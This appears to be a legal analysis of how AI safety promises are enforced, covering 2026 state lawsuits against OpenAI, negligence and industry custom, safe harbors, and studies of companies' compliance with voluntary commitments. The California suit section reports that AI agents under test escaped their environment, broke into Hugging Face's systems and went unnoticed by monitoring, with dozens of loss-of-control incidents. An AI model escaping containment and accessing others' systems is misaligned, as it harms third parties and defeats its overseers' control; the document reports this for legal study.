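Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses several OpenAI companies, and Altman personally, of violating the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and of creating a public nuisance, a legal wrong that harms the community. It cites OpenAI's assurances to parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, Altman's description of GPT-5 as a team of "Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", and a statement that safety is "core to our mission". The last of these is an aspiration and would be weak evidence alone, but alongside the specific assurances to parents it helps the state argue that OpenAI gave families a misleading overall impression. Florida wants damages and an order to stop the practices.

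Later that month a coalition of state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI, which told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). On 14 October eight states sued the company: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), each sued in its own state court and accused OpenAI of advertising its chatbot as safe when its design choices put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger.

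Mint reported that the eight states rely on consumer protection law and on OpenAI's promotion of ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people. They allege that the chatbot can reinforce delusions and give dangerous medical advice. The states want civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims, and some also want OpenAI to delete data it allegedly collected unlawfully from minors. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that no system is perfect and pointed to parental controls, break reminders and other protections.

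California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, concerns how the company develops its models more than how it sells them. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. The unfair competition claim relies on OpenAI's assurances that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and secure test environments, which California says misled customers and the public.

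These assurances are much closer to fact than to aspiration, because whether someone was constantly watching the tests has a true or false answer. California alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped and learned of the break-in only when the victim told it. The state also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed attacks. Even so, the reported incidents would make "strict control" hard to defend if OpenAI used words that strong.

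California further alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. A breach of those policies could help show that the company's public account of its safeguards was untrue, even though the policies themselves can't have misled customers who never saw them.

The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. A million violations would cost a defendant $2.5 billion, so the total depends heavily on whether a court counts statements, customers or something else. California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Pusateri said that the company had published technical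 and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major lab had identified. That last point has little bearing on the deception claim, because other companies' difficulties don't affect whether OpenAI's statements about its own testing were true.

A day later Oregon filed a $2 billion suit. Konnath (2026) reported that the state's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, accused OpenAI of endangering children and lying to parents about how safe ChatGPT is. The legal theory resembles that of the October suits. OpenAI had already responded to those suits by describing its protections for young users.

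None of these cases appears to rest on a promise OpenAI made to a government. The marketing section of Florida's complaint quotes advertisements, social media posts and OpenAI's website. The opening paragraphs of California's complaint do not cite the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments or OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the state. Accounts of the October suits and Oregon's suit describe claims about ChatGPT's safety for ordinary users.

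A plausible reason is that parents see advertisements but few have read the Seoul commitments, so a state can more easily show that an advertisement influenced them. Advertisements also tend to make claims about the product a family is using, whereas the promises to governments mostly concern how companies test for rare and extreme dangers. A voluntary commitment could still support a case if a developer used it to win customers, for example by telling hospitals that it complied with the Accord.

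### Why a company might promise less

Even if the states won completely, OpenAI would be held only to its own statements. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign the Accord, so ignoring it wouldn't be deceptive unless they claimed to follow it. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that commentators have questioned how clear and strict the controls are, and adds that the controls don't appear to apply to the broader AI industry.

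A company that loses a deception case can comply by changing either its conduct or its claims. If a court ordered OpenAI only to stop misleading people about ChatGPT's safety, the company could obey by removing the misleading claims from its advertising, without changing ChatGPT. California is trying to prevent this by requesting monitoring and secure testing.

This gives companies an incentive to make vaguer promises. Suppose one developer promises an external audit of every model and audits nine out of ten, while another promises nothing and audits none. The first is safer on this measure, but only the first has made a false claim. Its lawyers may advise it to say next time that it "aims to" use external audits "where appropriate", which would protect the company but tell customers less about what it does.

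The history of the Accord fits this pattern. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter article that accuses the large developers of using safety rules to burden smaller rivals, points out that the 308-word document's demands are weaker than those its signatories had made in public that month. Fear of the FTC may have played little part, since the administration's opposition to heavy regulation and the need for six competitors to agree on a single page could also explain the difference. Whatever the cause, the text is harder to enforce than the executives' statements.

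Other pressures push companies to say more about safety. Mehta argued that their biggest incentive to keep their commitments is that people will use AI more if they trust it, and that trust is low. According to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, three-quarters of Americans in a September poll thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent major damage. A developer that says nothing about safety gives up the chance to win those people over. It may also have no choice, since laws such as California's SB 53 require large developers to publish safety frameworks.

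Enforcement can also come too late. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has argued that the law would punish companies that neglect security. Safety advocates reply that such laws apply only after the damage has occurred. The FTC can bring a deception case before anyone is injured, but someone first has to discover that the company isn't doing what it said, and broken promises about internal testing have often come to light only after a visible accident.

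Some claims don't depend on what a company said, so saying less doesn't protect against them either. In its public nuisance claim, California alleges that unsafe testing endangered other people's computer systems and that the potential harm outweighs the testing's social value. If a court accepts that theory, a developer that made no promises could face the same claim.

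## Industry custom and the duty of reasonable care

Negligence law could make a safety promise matter even to a developer that never signed one, because it applies to everyone, and a court deciding whether one company was careful enough may look at what other companies in the same trade do. Deception law can't do this, since it can hold a company only to what the company itself has said.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, meaning the precautions a sensible person would take in the same situation. It is part of tort law, which lets people claim compensation for civil wrongs. The injured person has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took too little care, and so caused their harm. Frontier developers already have considerable exposure to such claims, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. They may have to pay compensation if their carelessness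 in developing, storing or releasing a model causes physical injury or property damage.

Financial and emotional harm is a harder case. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) defends negligence as the best general basis for AI liability, but argues that courts should widen the duty of care so that developers owe compensation for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would.

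A negotiated safety commitment could affect developers that never signed it. Suppose several developers promise to hire external auditors and then do so regularly enough that it becomes an industry custom. If a model from a developer with no auditor later injures someone, that person could cite the custom as evidence that a careful developer would have hired one. The developer would gain little by replying that it never signed the commitment, because the claim rests on its competitors' conduct rather than their promises.

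### The tugs without radios

A federal appeals court in New York decided the leading case on custom, *The T.J. Hooper*, in 1932. In March 1928 two tugs, the T.J. Hooper and the Montrose, left Virginia for northern ports, each towing three barges of coal. Around midnight on 8 March they passed in fair weather the Delaware Breakwater, the only refuge on that stretch of coast. A gale caught them off New Jersey the next day. The last barge in each tow began to leak, and both sank on 10 March after the tugs took off their crews.

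The government broadcast weather forecasts by radio from Arlington, Virginia, twice a day. Four other tugs with three loaded barges had set out on the same afternoon, and all four took shelter behind the breakwater. Three of their masters testified that they had received the radio reports. The Hooper and the Montrose had radios too, but the sets belonged to their masters and neither worked properly. The owners of the lost coal and barges blamed the company that owned these two tugs.

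The trial judge, Coxe (1931), ruled against the tug company because it had fallen below the customary standard of its trade. One master had testified that 90 percent of coastwise tugs carried radios, and Coxe concluded that the practice was almost universal.

Judge Learned Hand, writing for the appeals court, reached the same result but read the evidence differently. Only one company supplied its tugs with radios. The rest, at most, relied on their crews to bring their own. The tug company could therefore argue that it had done what nearly every other owner did, but Hand held that this was not a defense. Reasonable care usually matches common practice, he wrote, but a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and "Courts must in the end say what is required."

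Hand had good evidence that this trade had lagged in adopting radios. A radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and a tug pulling half a mile of heavy barges could hardly maneuver once a storm arrived. Both masters also admitted, one more firmly than the other, that they would have sought shelter if they had heard the forecast. The tug company had to share the loss with the owner of the barges, which were themselves unfit for the voyage.

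Some 250 later opinions cite the case, often for Hand's remark that some precautions are so important that even "universal disregard" does not excuse omitting them. Hand did not need to go that far, because some tugs had radios and others did not, so there was "no custom at all." In that situation, a court could at least say that the companies taking the precaution "were right, and the others too slack."

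This narrower ground fits frontier AI better than the famous remark does. Six companies have endorsed external audits and others have not, so an injured person could argue that part of the industry already considers auditing a necessary precaution. The comparison is weaker on reliability, because tug masters knew what a radio did, whereas there is little evidence on how often an AI audit finds the flaw that matters.

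*Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing fault in AI systems, applies Hand's reasoning to the records that developers already keep. It argues that the availability of safety logs and risk assessments creates a duty to act on them, just as the availability of radios created a duty to listen for weather warnings. But Hand also relied on the radio's low cost and proven usefulness. The argument is therefore persuasive for a log showing that a model is attacking someone else's computers, because the log is easy to read and the danger is plain, but less persuasive for a new testing method that nobody has validated.

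### How much weight custom carries

The modern rule appears in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American tort law that courts often follow. Following a custom is evidence that conduct is not negligent "but does not preclude a finding of negligence," as quoted in Open Casebook, a library of teaching materials. Under the same rule, departing from a custom in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence, but a jury doesn't have to find the company negligent. Under New Mexico's standard jury instruction, published by NMOneSource, following a custom is likewise evidence of ordinary care "but it is not conclusive."

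If auditing became customary, the outsider would therefore have to explain why it had not audited its model, but it could still win. It might show that the model was too weak to cause serious harm, or that it had spent the money on a better precaution.

Courts consider custom partly because it shows that a precaution is practical. If five developers can afford an auditor, a sixth of similar size will struggle to argue that it can't. Custom also reflects what many people have learned from experience. AI practices are at a disadvantage here because, as Hurwitz and Lu (2026) point out in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, a custom in a new field contains little such learning. Standards for railroads and cars mostly followed decades of accidents. The Accord's signatories agreed on external auditors before most of them had much experience of using one.

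Hurwitz and Lu surveyed a fairly small sample of reported cases involving technology, using ChatGPT to help with research and drafting. They found that courts almost never treat compliance with a standard as conclusive, and that failure to comply is rarely enough by itself to establish liability. Courts are also wary of using a later standard to prove what careful companies were doing earlier, although they may accept it as evidence that a precaution was feasible. For example, a person injured by a model released in July 2026 could cite the audits that developers agreed to in September as evidence that audits were possible, but not that they were customary in July.

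Courts may take years to decide how these rules apply to AI. Hurwitz and Lu mention *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's death that raised the question of whether a chatbot is a product. A trial court allowed important claims to proceed in May 2025, but by January 2026 the parties had reportedly settled. If other prominent cases also settle, companies may change their practices to avoid lawsuits while appeals courts have little chance to say what reasonable care requires.

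### Weighing an audit's cost against the harm it prevents

Hand's opinion in the tug case left courts free to demand more than custom, but didn't give them a method for deciding how much more. He supplied one in 1947, in another case about a barge. Under his test, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden is less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Lawyers write this as B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Harvard's JOLT Digest applies the formula to human oversight of AI.

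Few precautions eliminate a risk entirely, so the useful figure for P is the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability. Suppose an external audit of a new model costs $20 million and reduces the chance of a $5 billion harm from 2 percent to 1 percent. The expected saving is:

(0.02 − 0.01) × $5 billion = $50 million

The audit saves $30 million more than it costs, so reasonable care may require it even if no developer has ever hired an auditor. But these numbers are invented, and fairly small changes to them would reverse the conclusion.

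| Version of the example | Cost of the audit | Expected saving | Does the formula favor it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original: risk falls from 2% to 1%, harm of $5 billion | $20 million | $50 million | Yes |
| The audit finds fewer flaws: risk falls from 2% to 1.8% | $20 million | $10 million | No |
| The harm would be $1 billion | $20 million | $10 million | No |
| The audit delays release, which costs another $40 million | $60 million | $50 million | No |
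| Minor update to an old model: risk falls from 0.2% to 0.1% | $20 million | $5 million | No |
| The harm would be $50 billion, but risk falls only from 2% to 1.9% | $20 million | $50 million | Yes |

The audit would break even at a risk reduction of 0.4 percentage points, a harm of $2 billion, or an audit cost of $50 million, with the other numbers unchanged in each case. The minor-update example suggests that a promise to audit every new model could exceed reasonable care for some models and match it for others.

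The developer's other precautions also matter. If the outsider had already spent $5 million on internal tests that cut the risk from 2 percent to 1.2 percent, an audit that brought it down to 1 percent would save only another $10 million. The outsider could then argue that it had found a cheaper way to be careful. Courts should also count against the audit any losses to the public, such as medical research that a delayed model would have sped up. Ramakrishnan sees it as an advantage of negligence law that it weighs such benefits, which a rule making developers pay for all harm would tend to ignore.

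*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper that considers developers' liability for AI agents, notes that scholars dispute this definition of negligence. One objection is that juries don't make such calculations, and another is that the formula puts a price on lives. For frontier AI, the more pressing problem is that nobody knows the numbers. If honest estimates of the reduction in risk ranged from 0.1 to 1 percentage point, the expected saving could be anywhere from $5 million to $50 million, and the formula would give no answer.

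Custom is most useful in this situation because a jury that can't estimate the benefit of an audit can still observe that well-informed companies chose to pay for one. The Accord is weaker evidence than it appears, though, because its signatories may have accepted audits to please the president or to avoid legislation. The tug masters who ran for shelter had no such motive, which is partly why Hand valued their example highly.

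An injured person who proves that the outsider should have hired an auditor can still lose on causation, because they must also show that an audit would more likely than not have prevented the harm. If 10,000 unaudited releases each carry a 2 percent risk of disaster, about 200 will end in one. If audits would have prevented 100 of those, the chance that an audit would have prevented any particular disaster is 50 percent, just short of "more likely than not." The injured person would need to prove something more specific, such as that auditors routinely catch that kind of flaw.

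### Whether frontier developers have a custom yet

The best evidence of what developers have in common is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of their safety frameworks by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The December 2025 edition covers twelve frameworks, including those of Amazon and Microsoft, which later stayed out of the Accord.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
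| --- | --- |
| Safeguards against misuse of released models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

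A lawyer could make a respectable argument from industry custom using the commitments at the top of this table. A developer that took no steps to protect its model weights would depart from a precaution that eleven of the twelve companies describe in writing. The commitments at the bottom provide weaker support, since five of the twelve frameworks contained no commitment to test for a model's full abilities.

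Some of the shared elements also differ in substance. Most of the frameworks cover biological weapons, for example, but the companies set their thresholds differently. Anthropic's threshold covers a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use such weapons. OpenAI's "high" threshold depends on how much the model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's depends on whether help to groups with low to medium resources would add to the expected harm "at severe scale". The same model could cross one company's threshold and not another's, so there is no common threshold that a court could hold an outsider to.

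The frameworks also differ in the dangers they cover. Google DeepMind's covers harmful manipulation and misalignment, while Meta's covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Cohere, a Canadian developer, focuses on more everyday harms such as malware and illegal discrimination.

The frameworks' wording can also be loose. METR counted oversight as present in all twelve, but defined it as an intention to set up oversight mechanisms. xAI's framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". Stated intentions don't establish a custom, and METR compared what the companies had written rather than what they did. A court would need evidence that their conduct matches before calling any of these practices customary.

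External auditing, the practice in the example, is still at an early stage. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* includes it with red-teaming and risk analysis among the emerging standards that create a baseline for other companies. That claim is plausible for red-teaming, which developers have promised since 2023, but premature for auditing. The Accord's deadline for hiring auditors has not yet passed, and a common practice is less likely to develop because the Accord is vague about what an audit involves. The companies also don't have to publish the results, as National Law Review points out, so outsiders may not be able to tell how similar the audits are.

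The same article notes that banks, manufacturers and healthcare companies routinely pay for independent testing. An injured person could use that to show that outside audits are workable in general. It wouldn't establish a custom among AI developers, but the example of the tugs suggests that a court might not need a custom if it thought the precaution was cheap and effective enough.

### A problem that every laboratory has

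OpenAI responded to California's suit by saying that the problem was one "identified by every major AI lab," according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That response resembles a defense based on custom. California isn't suing for negligence, but OpenAI or another developer may well raise such a defense in a future negligence case.

As it stands, the reply doesn't establish a custom, because it describes a shared problem rather than shared precautions. Every tug on the coast faced storms in March 1928, but what mattered was the precautions their owners had taken. If every major laboratory knew that models might escape their test environments, the danger was foreseeable, and a developer that knows of a danger has more reason to guard against it. California's attorney general made a related point when he noted that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks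 for nearly a decade.

OpenAI could improve the argument by showing that other developers tested similar models behind similar barriers and monitored them no more closely. The incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 would help, since they suggest the failure wasn't due to unusual carelessness at one company. Under the Restatement rule, a jury could count this in OpenAI's favor. But Hand's ruling would allow the jury to find that the whole industry had lagged. The other laboratories would look "too slack" if even one had isolated its tests properly at a bearable cost.

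The best version of the defense is that nobody knew how to do better at the time. Lawyers at Hogan Lovells expect AI companies to argue that no settled standard existed and that plaintiffs are judging them with hindsight. This argument has some force when a system behaved in a way that surprised the whole field, but much less when a company skipped ordinary precautions such as cutting a test system off from the internet or having someone check the logs.

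Ramakrishnan would make the defense less useful by adding a "malfunction doctrine" to negligence law. If a model did something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, the injured person could take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer had been careless. Breaking into another company's servers seems a clear example. The developer could still present evidence of industry practice, but could no longer get the case dismissed just because the victim could not identify the missing precaution. No court has yet adopted the proposal for AI.

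### Breaking one's own stricter rules

A developer's commitments may also count against it in a negligence case, even if they prove nothing about the rest of the industry. Suppose a developer promises to audit every model, skips one, and that model injures someone. American courts disagree about whether the jury should hear about the broken commitment.

California courts generally let the jury hear evidence of a defendant's own safety rules. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles*, a 1968 case about a police officer's driving, the Supreme Court of California held that the trial court should have admitted the police department's safety bulletins. The bulletins were evidence of what due care required, and the officer's failure to follow them was evidence of negligence. The court drew on an earlier railroad case, in which a company's rule showed what care the company thought appropriate for other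 people's safety.

Other courts worry about punishing companies for setting themselves high standards. An article on JD Supra, written to help financial institutions keep their policies out of evidence, collects many of the decisions. The Texas Supreme Court held that a trucking company's policy on inspecting trailers did not by itself establish the standard of care. In a case about Walmart's manual on mopping up spills, Indiana's highest court reasoned that a company may adopt a rule for reasons unrelated to safety, such as keeping its stores looking tidy. Federal appeals courts have said that liability for breaking internal rules would penalize businesses that "strive for excellence" and tempt others to write undemanding rules.

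New York's rule is stricter. Judges there must exclude an internal rule that demands more than reasonable care, as USLAW, a network of law firms, explains in an article on company policies. In its example, a cinema had a policy of checking its aisles every 15 to 20 minutes, and a customer who tripped over a child in the aisle could not use that policy against the cinema. This protects companies that set themselves higher standards than the law requires, but it is hard to apply to a new technology. To decide whether a promise to audit every model goes beyond reasonable care, a judge first has to know what reasonable care requires, which is what the parties are disputing.

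Even in New York, the documents behind an internal rule may matter as evidence of what a company knew. In a decision on FindLaw about a child who fell from a top bunk, an appeals court held that breaking an internal policy stricter than the law was not evidence of negligence. But staff had testified that they knew unguarded top bunks were dangerous, which raised a question for trial. Frontier safety frameworks record a great deal of this kind of knowledge, so a company that has published a threshold for dangerous hacking ability can hardly claim later that it never considered the risk.

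Hardly any court treats a company's own rule as conclusive, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. California's approach seems better for safety frameworks. Companies write these specifically to prevent serious harm to other people, so Indiana's concern about rules about tidy floors hardly applies. The concern about incentives is more serious, because this kind of liability, like deception law, could encourage weaker promises. Ramakrishnan warns that developers who fear being sued may also avoid investigating or disclosing new risks. California's approach matters most in practice because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there.

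Safety commitments do little to bind companies that did not make them. In a case from the JD Supra collection, a Virginia court observed that one hospital's policies were unlikely to prove the custom of the whole medical profession. Similarly, Anthropic's framework alone is weak evidence of what Mistral or a new startup should do. A precaution that appears in eleven frameworks is much better evidence, if the companies actually take it.

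### Safe harbors for companies that comply

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a safe harbor, or conditional protection from liability, for developers that join a system of private oversight. These developers would be immune from tort claims over harm that users caused by misusing their models. They would remain liable for harm from their own use of the models and under statutes such as consumer protection laws, so deception cases could continue.

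The proposal also describes a weaker option, a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. A court would assume that a participating developer had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise. Lawmakers could extend this presumption to every kind of tort claim, but according to the proposal, it might not be enough of an incentive for some companies to join.

Either version would need legislation. Hurwitz and Lu found that standards rarely shield companies from liability unless a law specifically gives them that effect, and a signed agreement between the White House and six companies can't change state tort law. Legislatures have passed such laws for other industries. Texas, for instance, presumes that a manufacturer isn't liable if its product met the relevant mandatory federal safety standard, but an injured person can overcome the presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate.

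A full safe harbor would reverse the lesson of the tugboat case, because an industry that met the agreed standard could fall short of reasonable care without being held liable. Suppose an approved auditor clears a model, but the developer knows of a $10 million fix that would prevent $50 million in expected harm from misuse. Negligence law gives the developer a reason to pay for the fix, which immunity would remove. However, immunity would also give developers less to fear from writing strict rules or looking for new dangers, which answers part of Ramakrishnan's concern. Ramakrishnan instead proposes regulation in advance, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers investigate and reduce their risks.

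A rebuttable presumption seems the safer compromise, since the injured person could still prove that the standard was too low. It would also put more pressure on outsiders than the Accord does now. Staying out wouldn't in itself make a developer negligent, but the developer would have to defend its precautions in court without the presumption that participating competitors would have.

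## Whether companies do what they promised

A safety promise can become industry custom only if companies keep it. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from their own publications, because few outsiders have been able to examine the companies' internal practices.

### The 2023 White House commitments

The most thorough check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It scored sixteen companies on their eight commitments to the Biden White House, using evidence the companies had made public by the end of 2024. Seven of them made the commitments in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

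The White House never specified what would count as keeping each commitment, so the researchers used the wording of the original text to split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitment to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators covering cybersecurity for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff had access. A company earned a point if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and nothing if the researchers couldn't find enough evidence. They ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team discussed their disagreements.

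The average score was 53.3 percent and the median 50 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3). Apple came last with 13.3 percent, though it had signed only about five months before the cutoff.

The scores on single indicators show where the gaps were:

| What the companies promised | Companies with public evidence of it, out of 16 |
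| --- | --- |
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report uses for which a model is unsuitable | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Red-team for all the risks the commitments list | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

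The companies did best at things that were easy to do or helped sell a model. Every developer wants customers to know what its models can do. All sixteen also got credit for joining a forum just by belonging to a consortium set up by the government's AI Safety Institute, but far fewer could show that they had shared any information.

Of the eight commitments, companies scored highest on the one to identify AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92.2 percent. That average is inflated because half of the companies made no audio or image models, and many of them got full marks for a promise that didn't apply to them. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 83.9 percent, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

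Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven had no public evidence of it, and none met all three indicators. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. Only the lower figure is possible, because the average would have been about 21 percent even if the other five companies had each met two of the three indicators. Companies averaged 34.4 percent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with eight scoring zero.

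The result for model weights complicates the argument that protecting them is already customary. Eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison promise to protect them, but Meta, Nvidia and Cohere, which have since published frameworks, were among the eleven companies with no public evidence of doing so at the end of 2024. A plaintiff would need to find out whether these companies have improved their security since then or had good security all along without disclosing it.

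### Why the early signatories did better

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, compared with 44.6 percent for the eight that signed in September. The two-month head start can't explain much of the gap, since both groups had more than fifteen months before the cutoff. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better.

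Their data support that suspicion. Six of the seven early signatories belong to the industry's Frontier Model Forum and averaged 74.4 percent. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7 percent, below the average of the later group. Signing early therefore seems to have done little by itself. The forum's members are also mostly very large companies with plenty of staff to write safety documents, so the study can't separate the effect of membership from that of size.

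If the leading companies were mostly doing what they would have done anyway, the commitments recorded existing practice more than they created new practice. That should worry a government that hopes to change an industry by negotiating commitments.

### What public documents can miss

Scoring companies on their own publications can understate how well they kept their commitments. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required them to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven without disclosing it. Some secrecy is also reasonable, since a detailed account of how a company protects its model weights would help someone steal them.

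The method can also make companies look better than they are. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company did something contrary elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. Under yes-or-no scoring, a week of red-teaming can also earn the same point as six months of it.

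The wording of the commitments also made compliance hard to judge. The two scorers initially agreed on only 75.6 percent of the scores, partly because it was unclear what "advancing privacy" required. Companies interpreted the text in their own favor. Meta, for example, claimed that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information, but the researchers counted this only as public reporting. If two trained readers disagree about a quarter of the cases, a jury would struggle to decide whether a company had followed the practice.

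### The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the summit in France in February 2025. Twelve of the twenty eventually published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi. Of the other two, IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts those two as failures, for a total of eight, and notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had kept the promise.

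Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, more than two years after the Seoul announcement. If peer pressure can't make companies that promised a framework write one, it is unlikely to persuade DeepSeek or Alibaba, which never signed the commitments.

The existing frameworks vary a good deal in quality. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, analyzes them, and reduces them, and who is in charge. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

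Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion would score 54 percent. The typical framework therefore contains about a third of what developers have collectively been willing to write down. The gap was widest in governance. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive for risk in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies did not mention internal audits.

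An injured person could use the 54 percent figure to argue that better promises are feasible, just as the radios on some tugs showed that radios were feasible. But a written promise is weaker evidence than an installed radio. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from a company outside the five leading developers, and Stelling and colleagues note that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. The researchers' nonprofit, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which ranked third. The researchers describe their benchmark as aspirational, so a low score means that a company is far from the practices of older industries, not necessarily that it is careless by the standards of its own.

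The newest assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using mainly public material available up to 3 June 2026, plus survey answers from five of the companies. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators. No company earned more than a C+.

The three assessments measure different things, but put side by side they show how much a company's record depends on the standard:

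| Company | Evidence of keeping the White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Strength of safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Grade average, where an A is 4.0 (Future of Life Institute) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 34% | 2.66 |
| Google | 76.7% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 66.7% | 21% | 1.32 |
| Amazon | 66.7% | 18% | Not graded |
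| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 0.65 |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | 0.33 |

OpenAI and Anthropic lead in every column. However, OpenAI could satisfy most of the vague White House promises even though its framework met only a third of a standard based on other dangerous industries. Meta scores slightly higher than Google on the text of its framework but much lower on the broader grade, which also counts factors such as research and testing.

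The institute has long campaigned for stronger action on AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. These are good reasons not to rely heavily on the letter grades, but they matter less for specific findings, such as whether a company has published a framework.

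For example, the reviewers found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Some outside testers examined models, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay theirs, and other companies revealed little about how independent their testers were or how freely they could publish. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished only after "some period of broad internal use". Three months after the reviewers stopped collecting evidence, the six signatories of the Accord endorsed external auditors, promising something most of them had yet to do.

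Companies also don't always follow their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Even a practice that companies follow has to last long enough for others to rely on it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best test of this because it was the first framework of its kind and the company has published every version. The first version, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards as models' abilities became more dangerous. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of dangerous abilities.

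The policy had some of its intended effects. Anthropic (2026) reports that the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that the next level of safeguards, activated in May 2025, was affordable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's release, which is one of the clearest cases of practical precedent in the AI industry.

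Anthropic had already adjusted the details several times. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, explaining that the faster schedule had left teams too little time to improve their methods. In May 2025, the month it activated the stricter safeguards, it narrowed the accompanying security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It said the dangers at that level didn't depend on such thefts. That may well be right, but relaxing the standard just as it took effect invites suspicion.

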